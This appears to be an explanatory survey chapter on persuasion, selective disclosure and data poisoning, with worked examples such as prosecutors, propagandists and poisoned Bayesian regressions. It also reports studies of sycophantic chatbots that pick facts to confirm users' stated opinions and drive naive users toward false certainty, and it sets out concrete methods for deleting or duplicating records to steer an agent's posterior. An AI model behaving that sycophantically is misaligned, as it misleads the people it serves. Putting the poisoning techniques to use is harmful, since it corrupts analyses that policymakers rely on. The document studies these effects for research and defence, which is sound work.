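Without advice, the company terminates every project and is right 70% of the time. If the company knew the true probabilities in the first column, the consultant would recommend every sustainable project and, to make her recommendation convincing, a third of the unsustainable but profitable ones. The company would still be right 70% of the time, and the consultant would get the decision she wanted 95% of the time.

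A company that assumes independence underestimates how often sustainable projects make money, so it is more sceptical than it should be and the consultant has to give it better evidence. The consultant now has to recommend 72% of the unsustainable but profitable projects. The company is right 75.8% of the time, and the consultant's success falls to 89.2%.

If the dependence is reversed, the same mistake hurts the company. The consultant does best to recommend every project that is both sustainable and profitable, and three in seven of the sustainable projects that lose money. The company thinks a recommended project has an even chance of being profitable, but the true figure is 28%. It is right only 62% of the time, so it would have done better to ignore her.

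### Whether the sender can commit

In the model so far, the sender cannot change or suppress a result. Without that constraint, the prosecutor would report guilt every time, and the judge would ignore him.

Some institutions bind senders in this way. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court case that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also note that major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. They prove that a sender without such commitment can never gain more than one with it from an informed receiver with the same prior, whatever form the communication takes, so the prosecutor's 60% is an upper limit.

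Lipnowski and colleagues study partial commitment. In their model, the institution that produces the report is independent with some probability, which they call its credibility. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses the message. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

In the courtroom, suppose a forensic laboratory follows its announced procedure with probability $\chi$, its credibility, and otherwise reports guilt on the prosecutor's orders. The judge still convicts on an accusation as long as no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants face one. If the announced procedure is perfectly accurate, innocent defendants are accused only through interference, with probability $1-\chi$. The prosecutor can therefore persuade her whenever $\chi$ is at least 4/7. At higher credibility, he builds errors into the procedure so that 3/7 of innocent defendants are still accused. If $\chi$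 is 0.8, for example, he chooses a procedure that accuses 2/7 of them, and interference raises the total to 3/7. He gets a 60% conviction rate at any credibility from 4/7 to 1. If credibility falls even slightly below 4/7, an accusation no longer persuades the judge, and he gets no convictions.

The central bank example also has a sudden collapse, but up to that point a weaker bank can benefit the firm, which is the receiver. With a fully credible bank, the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If credibility falls to 2/3, the leader's original report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so she commissions one that reveals the state of the economy exactly. Because the report may have been interfered with, a favourable one raises the firm's belief that the economy is good only to 3/4, which is just enough to persuade it. The firm's expected profit rises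 to 1/3, while average investment falls from 3/2 to 4/3. Below 2/3, no report can persuade the firm to invest more, so it returns to the small investment and a profit of 1/4. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such drops are common but rarely occur right at full credibility, so a sender whose commitment is almost perfect usually does almost as well as the theory predicts.

A sender might also keep its official experiment honest and run others in secret. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and can then privately run more and show only the results it likes. The sender cannot get its full commitment payoff if two conditions hold: the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could benefit from selective disclosure after its best public experiment.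 The second condition fails for the prosecutor, because once his investigation has cleared a defendant, the judge is certain of innocence and no further evidence can change her mind. It holds for the head of state, because a firm with a belief of 1/4 might still respond to good news.

A sender does not always need to commit publicly to an experiment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender that runs all its experiments privately and discloses whichever results it likes, each labelled with the experiment that produced it. Under fairly general conditions, this sender does as well as one that can commit in at least one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The receiver in that equilibrium knows that the sender may be withholding results.

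Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory with 384 students. The computer drew a ball from an urn of one red ball and two blue ones. A receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and a sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose how often to send each message for each colour. This choice was binding with a probability that both players knew. Otherwise, the sender could revise it after seeing the ball. In theory, a sender whose choice is always binding reports red for every red ball and for half of the blue ones.

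The researchers measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make on seeing the message. When the choice had a 20% chance of being binding, the theory predicts a correlation of 0, and the average was 0.00. At 80% and 100%, it predicts 0.50, and the averages were 0.33 and 0.34. Senders used commitment to become more believable, but many used it badly. In the 80% condition, about 46% of strategies were close to the theoretical optimum. In another 30%, the sender reported red whatever the ball's colour, even in the binding stage, and so persuaded nobody. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness.

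Senders were much more informative when the rules allowed them to stay silent but not to lie. Under full commitment, the correlation averaged 0.77, although the theory predicts 0.50 here too, since a sender can use silence in place of a false report.

The receivers were not perfect Bayesians, but stronger evidence did make them more likely to guess red. Most acted as if they had a threshold, which varied from person to person. The theoretical optimum is too weak for such an audience because evidence that only just makes a perfect Bayesian indifferent leaves many real people unconvinced. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that a sender who could lie would have earned the most with a correlation of about 0.60. A prosecutor facing human judges would similarly have to accuse fewer innocent people than in the theoretical optimum.

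### Receivers who learn from experience

Many receivers know neither the true frequencies nor the sender's experiment, and have to infer what a signal means from what followed it in the past. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies such a receiver over $T$ rounds. In each round the sender sees the state and sends a signal, and the receiver picks an action using an algorithm that learns from earlier rounds. The sender makes no commitments and can change what its signals mean at any time.

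Regret measures how well the receiver has learned. Let $\omega_t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the state, signal and action in round $t$, let $v$ be the receiver's payoff, and let $d$ be a fixed rule that assigns an action to each signal. The receiver's average regret is the most that any such rule would have added to its payoff:

$$\max_d\;\frac{1}{T}\,E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v(\omega_t,d(s_t))-v(\omega_t,a_t)\big]$$

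A no-regret algorithm's average regret shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Swap regret is a stricter measure in which the rule may also depend on the action the receiver chose, as in "whenever I saw signal 1 and chose to sell, buy instead". Standard methods can make either kind of regret vanish.

Against any no-regret receiver, the sender can get close to the classic optimum, its best payoff under full commitment against an informed receiver. It only has to use the same experiment in every round, and it needs to know a bound on the receiver's regret but not the receiver's algorithm. The receiver learns from experience what the signals mean, which takes the place of commitment. The classic experiment leaves the receiver indifferent, so a small mistake by the receiver could greatly reduce the sender's payoff. The sender therefore makes its evidence slightly more convincing than the theory requires.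 The resulting loss is proportional to the square root of the average regret. For standard algorithms it shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so the sender needs 10,000 times as many rounds to reduce it tenfold.

Some no-regret receivers allow the sender to do much better than the classic optimum. Lin and Chen prove this for mean-based algorithms, which strongly favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far for the current signal. The widely used multiplicative weights method is one such algorithm. Lin and Chen's example has two equally likely states and three actions. The table gives the payoffs. It sets the sender's payoff from the middle action to 0 in both states, as their calculation requires.

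| Action | Receiver's payoff in state A | Receiver's payoff in state B | Sender's payoff in state A | Sender's payoff in state B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | slightly above 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The sender wants the receiver to choose Right in state B. But an informed receiver prefers Middle when it thinks B is more likely than A, and when it thinks B is no more likely than A, the sender expects to gain nothing from Right. The sender's best expected payoff in classic Bayesian persuasion is therefore 0.

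Against a mean-based learner, the sender is honest for the first half of the rounds. It sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B, and the receiver learns to answer with Left and Middle, respectively. Then the sender swaps the signals. Signal 1 now means B, and Left soon loses the small positive total payoff it had built up after this signal. Middle would now be the right answer, but its total is far below zero from the first half. The receiver therefore chooses Right, and the sender gets 2 each time. Signal 2 now means A, but Middle's total after this signal is so high that the receiver keeps choosing it almost to the end, and the sender loses nothing in these rounds. Over the whole game the sender averages about 1/2 per round.

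The receiver has almost no ordinary regret, because no fixed response to the two signals would have earned it more than about 0 overall. But its swap regret is large, because nearly every time it chose Right after signal 1, the state was B and Middle would have earned it 1. This happened in about a quarter of all rounds.

Lin and Chen prove that a receiver with no swap regret cannot be exploited in this way. The sender's average payoff is at most the classic optimum plus a term proportional to the receiver's average swap regret, which shrinks to zero over time. This bound holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and changes its signals every round. The proof treats each pair of signal and action as one combined signal. A receiver with no swap regret responds almost optimally to what each combined signal meant on average over the whole game. The game is therefore equivalent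 to showing such a receiver one fixed experiment, which cannot earn the sender much more than the classic optimum. The bound can fail if the receiver has private information.

The prosecutor couldn't use this trick, because the judge has only two verdicts. Replacing all the judge's convictions with acquittals is the same as always acquitting, which is a fixed rule, so ordinary regret already covers it. If her average regret is 0.01 per case, her wrongful convictions can exceed her correct ones by at most 1 per 100 cases, so she convicts at most 61 defendants in 100.

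Even the exploited learner in Lin and Chen's example averages 0, the same as it would have without any signals. Over time, any no-regret learner does at least about as well as if it had ignored the sender, because "always take the same action" is one of the fixed rules in the definition of regret. It doesn't need a correct prior or a correct model of the sender. A judge who wrongly believes that 30% of defendants are guilty would learn from experience that only about one in five of those accused is, and would stop convicting. But she can learn this only if she finds out afterwards who was guilty, which courts seldom do.

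## Showing only some of the true facts

In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver sees every result of the sender's experiment. A sender who can hold results back can also select true facts that support a conclusion the full set would refute.

### Ten heads out of twenty flips

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the coin being biased. The coin is fair. A sender flips it 20 times, gets 10 heads and 10 tails, and shows the agent only the heads.

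Each head is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable if the coin is biased. A naive agent multiplies ten of these ratios and gets about 28.9, which takes its odds from 1:9 to about 3.2:1 and its posterior to 0.76. An informed agent knows that the sender made 20 flips and shows every head, so it infers that the other ten flips were tails. Each tail has a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the posterior odds are

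$$\frac{1}{9}\times 1.4^{10}\times 0.6^{10}\approx 0.019$$

The informed agent's probability that the coin is biased therefore falls to 0.02.

A sender who reports only the heads can usually make the naive agent think that the coin is probably biased. Seven heads are enough, and a fair coin gives at least seven in 20 flips 94% of the time. If the sender reported every flip, the chance that the agent would ever think this would be at most 1 in 9.

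The informed agent's conclusion depends on the filter. If the sender had kept flipping until it had ten heads to show, the agent would see ten heads whichever coin it was, and its belief would stay at 0.1. The agent can also handle some uncertainty about the number of flips. If it thinks 10 flips and 20 flips were equally likely, ten heads still lower its belief to about 0.04. Ten heads in ten flips would be very unlikely, so the agent becomes 98% sure that ten tails are missing.

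### How silence can bring everything out

An agent that expects a sender to hide bad news can sometimes force the sender to reveal everything. Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely. The seller knows the grade and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay whatever they expect the grade to be.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 3. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 would do better by proving their grades. Once they do, a silent seller must have a grade of 1, 2 or 3, so buyers pay only 2 for a product without proof. A seller with grade 3 now gains by proving it, which lowers the price of an unproven product to 1.5. A seller with grade 2 then does the same. Only sellers with grade 1 stay silent, so buyers know every seller's grade, even the silent ones'.

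Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

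In the coin example, an agent with this attitude counts every missing flip as a tail, so the sender no longer gains by hiding tails and hurts itself by hiding heads.

### When silence stays ambiguous

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If a certificate costs more than 1, a seller with grade 2 stays silent even when buyers assume that a silent seller has grade 1.

The argument also requires the agent to know what the sender wants. A manager prefers to hide bad news if she is about to sell shares in her company, and good news if she is about to buy them. An investor who can't tell whether she is buying or selling can't read her silence as bad news. The agent must also notice that something is missing, but an intruder who deletes rows from a dataset may leave no visible gap.

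The most important failure, which Ronald Dye analysed in 1985, occurs when the agent cannot tell whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose that only half of the sellers have a certificate, whatever their grade, and the rest have nothing to show. Sellers with certificates for grades 3, 4 and 5 still disclose them. Those with grades 1 and 2 stay silent and pass for sellers without certificates. The average grade among silent sellers is then

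$$\frac{0.5\times 3+0.2\times 1.5}{0.5+0.2}\approx 2.57$$

A seller who hides a grade of 1 gets 2.57 instead of 1. This comes at the expense of honest sellers without certificates, whose products are worth 3 on average but also sell for 2.57. Informed buyers pay the right price on average, but they can no longer tell a grade 1 product from an uncertified grade 5 product.

If 90% of sellers have certificates, only sellers with grade 1 hide theirs, and the price buyers pay a seller who shows no certificate falls to about 1.71. An adversary therefore gains by making it plausible that it has nothing to report. Registering clinical trials in advance makes this harder, because readers then know which results should exist.

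People are often too trusting when information is withheld from them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

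This kind of generosity prevents unravelling even when every seller has a certificate. If buyers pay 2.2 for a product without proof, sellers with grades 1 and 2 both stay silent, and their products are worth 1.5 on average. Unlike the buyers in Dye's case, these buyers lose money, because they are wrong about how sellers choose what to show.

### How far omissions can mislead a naive agent

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an observer that uses facts about the present to predict the future. An adversary sees all the facts and hides up to $k$ of them. The observer updates correctly on the rest, but it doesn't know about the adversary, so it treats the hidden facts as missing at random.

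They prove that in some settings the observer's beliefs can become as wrong as possible. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each with a 0.69% chance of being faulty, and it fails if any part is faulty. An inspector who has read no reports rightly gives the machine about a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Typically about seven parts are faulty. Suppose exactly seven are, and the supplier hides the reports on them. The inspector reads 993 good reports and assumes that the seven unreported parts are as likely to be sound as any others. She now gives the machine a 95% chance of working, even though it is certain to fail.

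As the number of parts grows and the fault rate falls at a suitable speed, her confidence approaches 100%, but she is almost always wrong. An informed inspector would have treated each of the seven missing reports as a fault.

The adversary may struggle to work out which facts to hide. Estornell and colleagues show that finding the most misleading facts to hide can be as hard as finding inputs that make a logical formula true, when the future can depend on the present facts through any such formula. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can then guarantee a result within even a polynomial factor of the best one. But the problem is easy if each fact adds a fixed amount to the probability of each outcome. Hiding a fact then has the same effect whatever else is hidden, so the adversary can rank the facts by that effect and hide the top $k$.

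This hardness gives the observer little protection, because it is a worst-case result. In simulations on random networks, Estornell and colleagues found that the simple method of hiding the most damaging fact, then the next most damaging, and so on, was highly effective.

### Selective sharing of research

In 1954, a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model to test whether this kind of selection could work on people who update by Bayes' rule.

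In the model, scientists compare two treatments. They know that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who favours B tests it a fixed number of times and shares the result with some colleagues. Policy makers run no tests. They start with a probability between 0 and 0.5 that B is better, and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.

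A propagandist who wants an audience to prefer option A to option B sees every scientist's results but passes on only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded. The propagandist doesn't invent any results or influence the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each setting and looked at the policy makers' beliefs after all the scientists were more than 99% sure that B was better. In one setting, 20 scientists each ran ten trials a round, and B succeeded 55% of the time. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. With the propagandist, the policy makers came to believe that A was better, although the effect was weaker for those who listened to more scientists.

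A policy maker's odds that B is better rise by a factor of 11/9 with each success and fall by the same factor with each failure, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. A study of ten trials has an average surplus of 1, but about 26% of these studies have more failures than successes. When all 20 scientists test B, the propagandist has about five unfavourable studies to pass on each round, which together contain about 16 more failures than successes. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists gets an average surplus of only 10 successes from them, which is too small to offset the propagandist's studies. She has to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists for the evidence she sees to favour B on average.

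She receives some of the unfavourable studies twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. If she recognises and ignores the duplicates, listening to nine scientists is enough.

The policy makers in this model are naive agents. Suppose one of them hears only from the propagandist, who sends her five studies with a total of 17 successes and 33 failures. She lowers her odds that B is better by a factor of about 25. If she knew that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist had passed on every unfavourable one, she would instead raise her original odds by a factor of about 16, because the propagandist would typically have had about ten unfavourable studies to send if B were worse than A.

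Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. The share of studies that point the wrong way falls from 26% when each study has ten trials to about 13% with 100 trials and less than 0.1% with 1,000. Adding more scientists can make things worse, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from, while policy makers with limited time still listen to the same number of scientists.

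Weatherall and colleagues also consider a propagandist who pays for new studies and publishes only the unfavourable ones. The best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. If the propagandist has enough money for 1,000 trials and runs each as a separate study, about 450 will be failures it can publish. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave the propagandist with nothing to publish. But when there are many scientists and the question is difficult, sharing other people's unfavourable results often works better than producing new ones, and it costs less.

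Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source and reported one study on each side every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but their beliefs were never more accurate than if they had seen two randomly chosen studies, and were often much less accurate. In the setting with ten trials per study, an average favourable study has a surplus of about 3.6 and an average unfavourable one a deficit of about 3.0. The policy makers gain about 0.5 a round from a balanced pair, compared with 2 from a random pair.

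### Chatbots that agree with their users

AI chatbots often validate whatever their users say, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. The researchers use a simple model to test whether this could happen to a user who reasons perfectly.

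The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, and her prior is 0.5. In each round, she first states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief, so if she gives the claim a probability of 0.7, she endorses it 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two data points, each of which supports the truth with probability 3/5, and tells her about one. With probability $\pi$, it chooses the one that most strengthens her belief in the opinion she just stated. Otherwise it chooses at random.

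Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% confident of the falsehood.

This chatbot supports true and false opinions equally readily. It has no goal of deceiving anyone and no knowledge of whether the claim is true. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) suggest why training for user satisfaction might produce this behaviour. Users who want to explore an idea and users who want confirmation can send the same messages without penalty, so the chatbot can't tell them apart and reinforces both in the same way.

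A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. If it is, she has about a 0.7% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood. If it is always sycophantic and free to invent data, her chance is 50%, because the data are unrelated to the truth and her early opinions determine what she ends up believing. Even at a sycophancy rate of $\pi=0.1$, her chance is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

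Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduces the rate, but not to the impartial baseline. The simulated rate was again significantly above that baseline from $\pi=0.1$ upwards, and the model's parameters imply a rate of about 15% when the chatbot is always sycophantic. Each data point has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of two does. Once the user leans towards the falsehood, the chatbot can therefore support it with a true statement in most rounds.

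An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not $\pi$, how often it is sycophantic. She starts with a uniform prior over $\pi$ and learns about both $\pi$ and the claim during the conversation. Her rate of false certainty stayed below 2% at every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent data, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values she quickly noticed the sycophancy and discounted the replies. When the chatbot was limited to true statements, the rate was above the baseline from $\pi=0.2$ upwards. This chatbot misled informed users more often than the inventing one, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selected facts are harder to detect than invented data.

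The informed user's errors are consistent with the martingale rule that her expected posterior equals her prior. Some conversations can leave her confident of the falsehood as long as enough others leave her confident of the truth. With even prior odds and a 99% threshold, Ville's inequality implies that at most 1 informed user in 99 becomes that confident of the falsehood. This limit applies to the average over the values of $\pi$ that she considers possible, so the rate can be higher at some values if it is lower at others. When the chatbot is only moderately sycophantic, its replies may happen to look like those of an impartial one, and she then trusts them too much.

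On average over those values of $\pi$, the informed user still does at least as well as she would without the chatbot. Sycophancy makes her worse off only compared with an impartial chatbot. The model's large effects are all on naive users, although Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in the rate could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that the martingale rule can hold for a naive user without protecting her. In the paper's model, the user states a hypothesis, again chosen according to her beliefs, and the chatbot generates examples that would be typical if that hypothesis were true. Each example therefore turns up exactly as often as she expects, and her average posterior equals her prior whatever the truth is. If 1,000 users each give a false hypothesis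 a probability of 0.3, their average belief in it stays at 0.3, but after long conversations about 300 of them are nearly certain of it. Ville's inequality does not rule this out, because it requires evidence that depends on the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and each participant first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another set that fitted the rule, and the researchers varied how it chose that set.

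| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When a chatbot shows 8-10-12 to someone who has guessed "even numbers that go up by two," the example gives that person no reason to become more confident, because the chatbot chose it to match the guess. It would have been some evidence if the chatbot had chosen it without regard to the guess, because random even numbers would rarely form such a pattern.

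Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm the participant's guess. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the uninstructed chatbot. Choosing examples that fit the guess rather than ones that contradicted it made a statistically significant difference to participants' confidence, but not to how often they found the rule. The task took about five minutes and had low stakes, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about.

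## Deleting, copying and altering data

Besides choosing which facts to pass on, an adversary with access to an agent's records can poison the data by deleting, copying or altering those records. Attackers also poison the text that language models learn from, but the effects are easiest to calculate for statistical models with an explicit prior and likelihood. The agents attacked here are all naive.

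### Attacks as weights on records

Carreau and colleagues describe an attack by giving each record a weight. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 adds a second copy. If $\theta$ is the unknown quantity and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the records, the agent's posterior becomes

$$P_w(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}$$

The restaurant owner who deletes one of two complaints and duplicates one of two compliments is using the weights 0, 1, 2 and 1.

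The attacker looks for the weights that bring this posterior closest to a target. A budget limits the total deletions and extra copies, because a large attack is easier to detect. Even a small budget leaves a huge number of options, such as the more than $10^{24}$ ways to delete 20 of 152 records. Carreau and colleagues therefore let the weights take fractional values at first, improve them step by step, and round them to whole numbers at the end. They measure the distance to the target by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With this measure the fractional problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

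This method requires the attacker to specify a target for everything the agent believes. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) lets the attacker specify only what it cares about, such as the average of one coefficient or the difference in expected payoff between two actions. The search is then no longer guaranteed to find the best fractional weights, but it still works well in the paper's experiments.

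### Which records are worth changing

Let $h(\theta)$ be the quantity that the attacker wants to move. Naveiro and colleagues show that a small change in the weight of record $i$ changes the agent's estimate of $h$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}E_w[h(\theta)]=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(h(\theta),\,\log P(x_i\mid\theta)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the values of $\theta$ that make $h$ high also tend to make the record more probable. To raise $h$, the attacker copies records with a large positive covariance and deletes those with a large negative one. A record that is equally probable under every value of $\theta$ has a covariance of zero, so changing its weight has no effect.

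With only two hypotheses, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the natural logarithm of the record's likelihood ratio, where $p$ is the agent's current probability. If a reader gives the restaurant a 0.3 probability of being good, a compliment with a likelihood ratio of 2 has a covariance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.69, or about 0.15. Copying the compliment raises the probability by 0.16, from 0.30 to 0.46. The two figures differ because the formula is exact only for very small changes in weight. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5, so an undecided agent is the easiest to influence.

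If the agent estimates an average from $n$ readings with normally distributed noise and a vague prior, the covariance is the reading's distance from the current estimate, divided by $n$. Deleting a reading of 30 from 100 readings that average 20 lowers the estimate by about 0.1. In a regression, which fits a line to the data, the records that most influence the slope lie far from the line and have unusual predictor values.

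Attackers benefit from noisy data. Carreau and colleagues simulated datasets of 100 records with a true slope of 0.3 and allowed the attacker ten changes. When the records lay close to the line, the attack had almost no effect. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the attack reduced the estimated slope to about 0.05.

### How far a few changes can move an estimate

Carreau and colleagues also attacked a model of house prices in Boston, fitted to 404 records. The attacker wanted the number of rooms to appear to have no effect on price. Changing 30 records, about 7% of the data, lowered the coefficient for rooms from 3.2 to 0.8, and changing 50 brought it close to zero. The attack deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, and it duplicated a house with many rooms and a middling price. The coefficient for a house's age hardly moved, because the attacker's target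 left it unchanged, so an analyst who checked that coefficient would not have noticed the attack.

Their most striking result uses data from a trial in Mexico that randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to have access to microcredit or not. The original data give an estimated effect on profit of −4.71, with a posterior standard deviation of 6.02. Deleting some records and duplicating others, 20 in all (0.12% of the data), raises the estimate to 6.28. The 95% credible interval, which the agent gives a 95% probability of containing the effect, then runs from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who relied on this analysis would probably expand the programme.

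The attack was easy because the original data left the effect very uncertain. The estimate moved by 11 units, only 1.8 of the original standard deviations. The attack also reduced the standard deviation to 3.22. If it had stayed at 6.02, the new interval would have extended down to about −5.5, leaving the policymaker without a clear answer. The profit data include extreme values, and deleting one extreme record from the treated group is enough to move the estimate far towards a positive effect.

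An attacker has to make more changes to the data to move a precise estimate. In a simulation by Naveiro and colleagues with 200 records, the attacker needed 100 changes to shift a coefficient from about 2 to 0, roughly 17 posterior standard deviations. Those changes also moved a second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7.

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can change a fixed share of it. Suppose an agent averages readings with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker deletes the highest 1%. The average falls by about 0.027, however many readings there are. With 100 readings, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, so the shift matters little. With 10,000 readings, it is 0.01, and the shift is 2.7 standard deviations. With a million, the shift is 27 standard deviations, and the agent is almost certain of a range that excludes the truth.

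The most effective records to delete are not always the obvious ones. Naveiro and colleagues attacked a model of zinc levels in 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the original data, frequently flooded sites have more zinc, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer hoping to build on the flood plain might want to hide this effect. Deleting 20 samples lowers the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

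Naveiro and colleagues compared this attack with a simpler one, which scores each sample by how strongly it seems to support a flooding effect and deletes the top 20. That lowered the effect only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. The better attack also deleted 20 samples, but only eight were the same. The samples also differ in elevation, organic matter and distance from the river, and the model expects neighbouring sites to be similar, so the influence of one sample depends on which others remain.

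### What the prior contributes

The attacker can change the weights on the records but not the prior, so a strong prior limits the damage. In the averaging example, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts for as much as 100 readings. If the agent has 100 real readings, this prior halves any shift that the attacker causes in their average. If the agent has 10,000, the prior reduces the shift by only about 1%.

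Carreau and colleagues tested several priors on the Boston data, making 30 changes each time. Under a vague prior, the coefficient for rooms fell from 3.15 to 0.61. A prior with a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 0.1 made little difference, and the coefficient fell from 3.14 to 0.67. With a variance of 0.01, it fell only from 3.10 to 1.38. A strong prior protects the estimate only if its mean is roughly right. An equally strong prior centred on zero would itself have pulled the coefficient much of the way towards zero, as the attacker intended.

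The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's prior if the data are plentiful. When Carreau and colleagues planned an attack using one prior and carried it out against an agent with another, it worked about as well as when the priors matched. Even against the strongest prior, the attacks lowered the coefficient to between 1.38 and 1.59, whichever prior the attacker had assumed.

### Reversing a decision with other people's data

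Many models divide their data into groups and assume that the groups resemble each other, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the groups are counties, for example, and one county has few measurements, the model bases its estimate for that county partly on data from the others. Those data in effect supply the county's prior, so an attacker can change the agent's prior for one county by deleting records from other counties.

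Naveiro and colleagues demonstrate this with a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across Minnesota's 85 counties. A regulator must decide whether to require protective work in a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and with the original data the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so she requires it. A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete records, but only from other counties. Deleting six records is not enough to change her decision, but deleting seven, from five of those counties, lowers the expected health cost to 1,976, and she drops the requirement.

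The deletions lower the predicted radon level in Lake County, which accounts for most of the reduction, and shrink the estimated spread between homes, which accounts for the rest. The spread matters because the model uses the logarithm of the radon level, while the health cost rises with the level itself, so a wider spread raises the average cost by adding some homes with very high levels.

Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the regulator's decision there was close. The expected benefit of the work exceeded its cost by only 188. The attacker also knew all the data, the prior, the likelihoods and the regulator's payoffs. Other decisions may take many more deletions to reverse, especially for an attacker who knows less.

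An attacker can easily reverse a decision that is close to its threshold, but the agent also loses little when that happens. If the original posterior was right, the regulator loses 188 on average for this home, although the developer saves 2,000. The loss becomes serious if she makes the same mistake for many homes, or if the attacker can also reverse decisions that were not close.

### Altering recorded values

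Deleting and copying limit the attacker to existing records, but altering values does not. Changing one of 100 readings from 20 to 120 raises the average by 1, and a larger change would raise it further. Likelihoods that allow for occasional extreme readings reduce the effect of such changes. *Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026) studies these attacks for a class of standard models in which the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. Naveiro and colleagues describe the attacker in that work as perturbing the numbers in the data to pull the posterior towards a complete target distribution.

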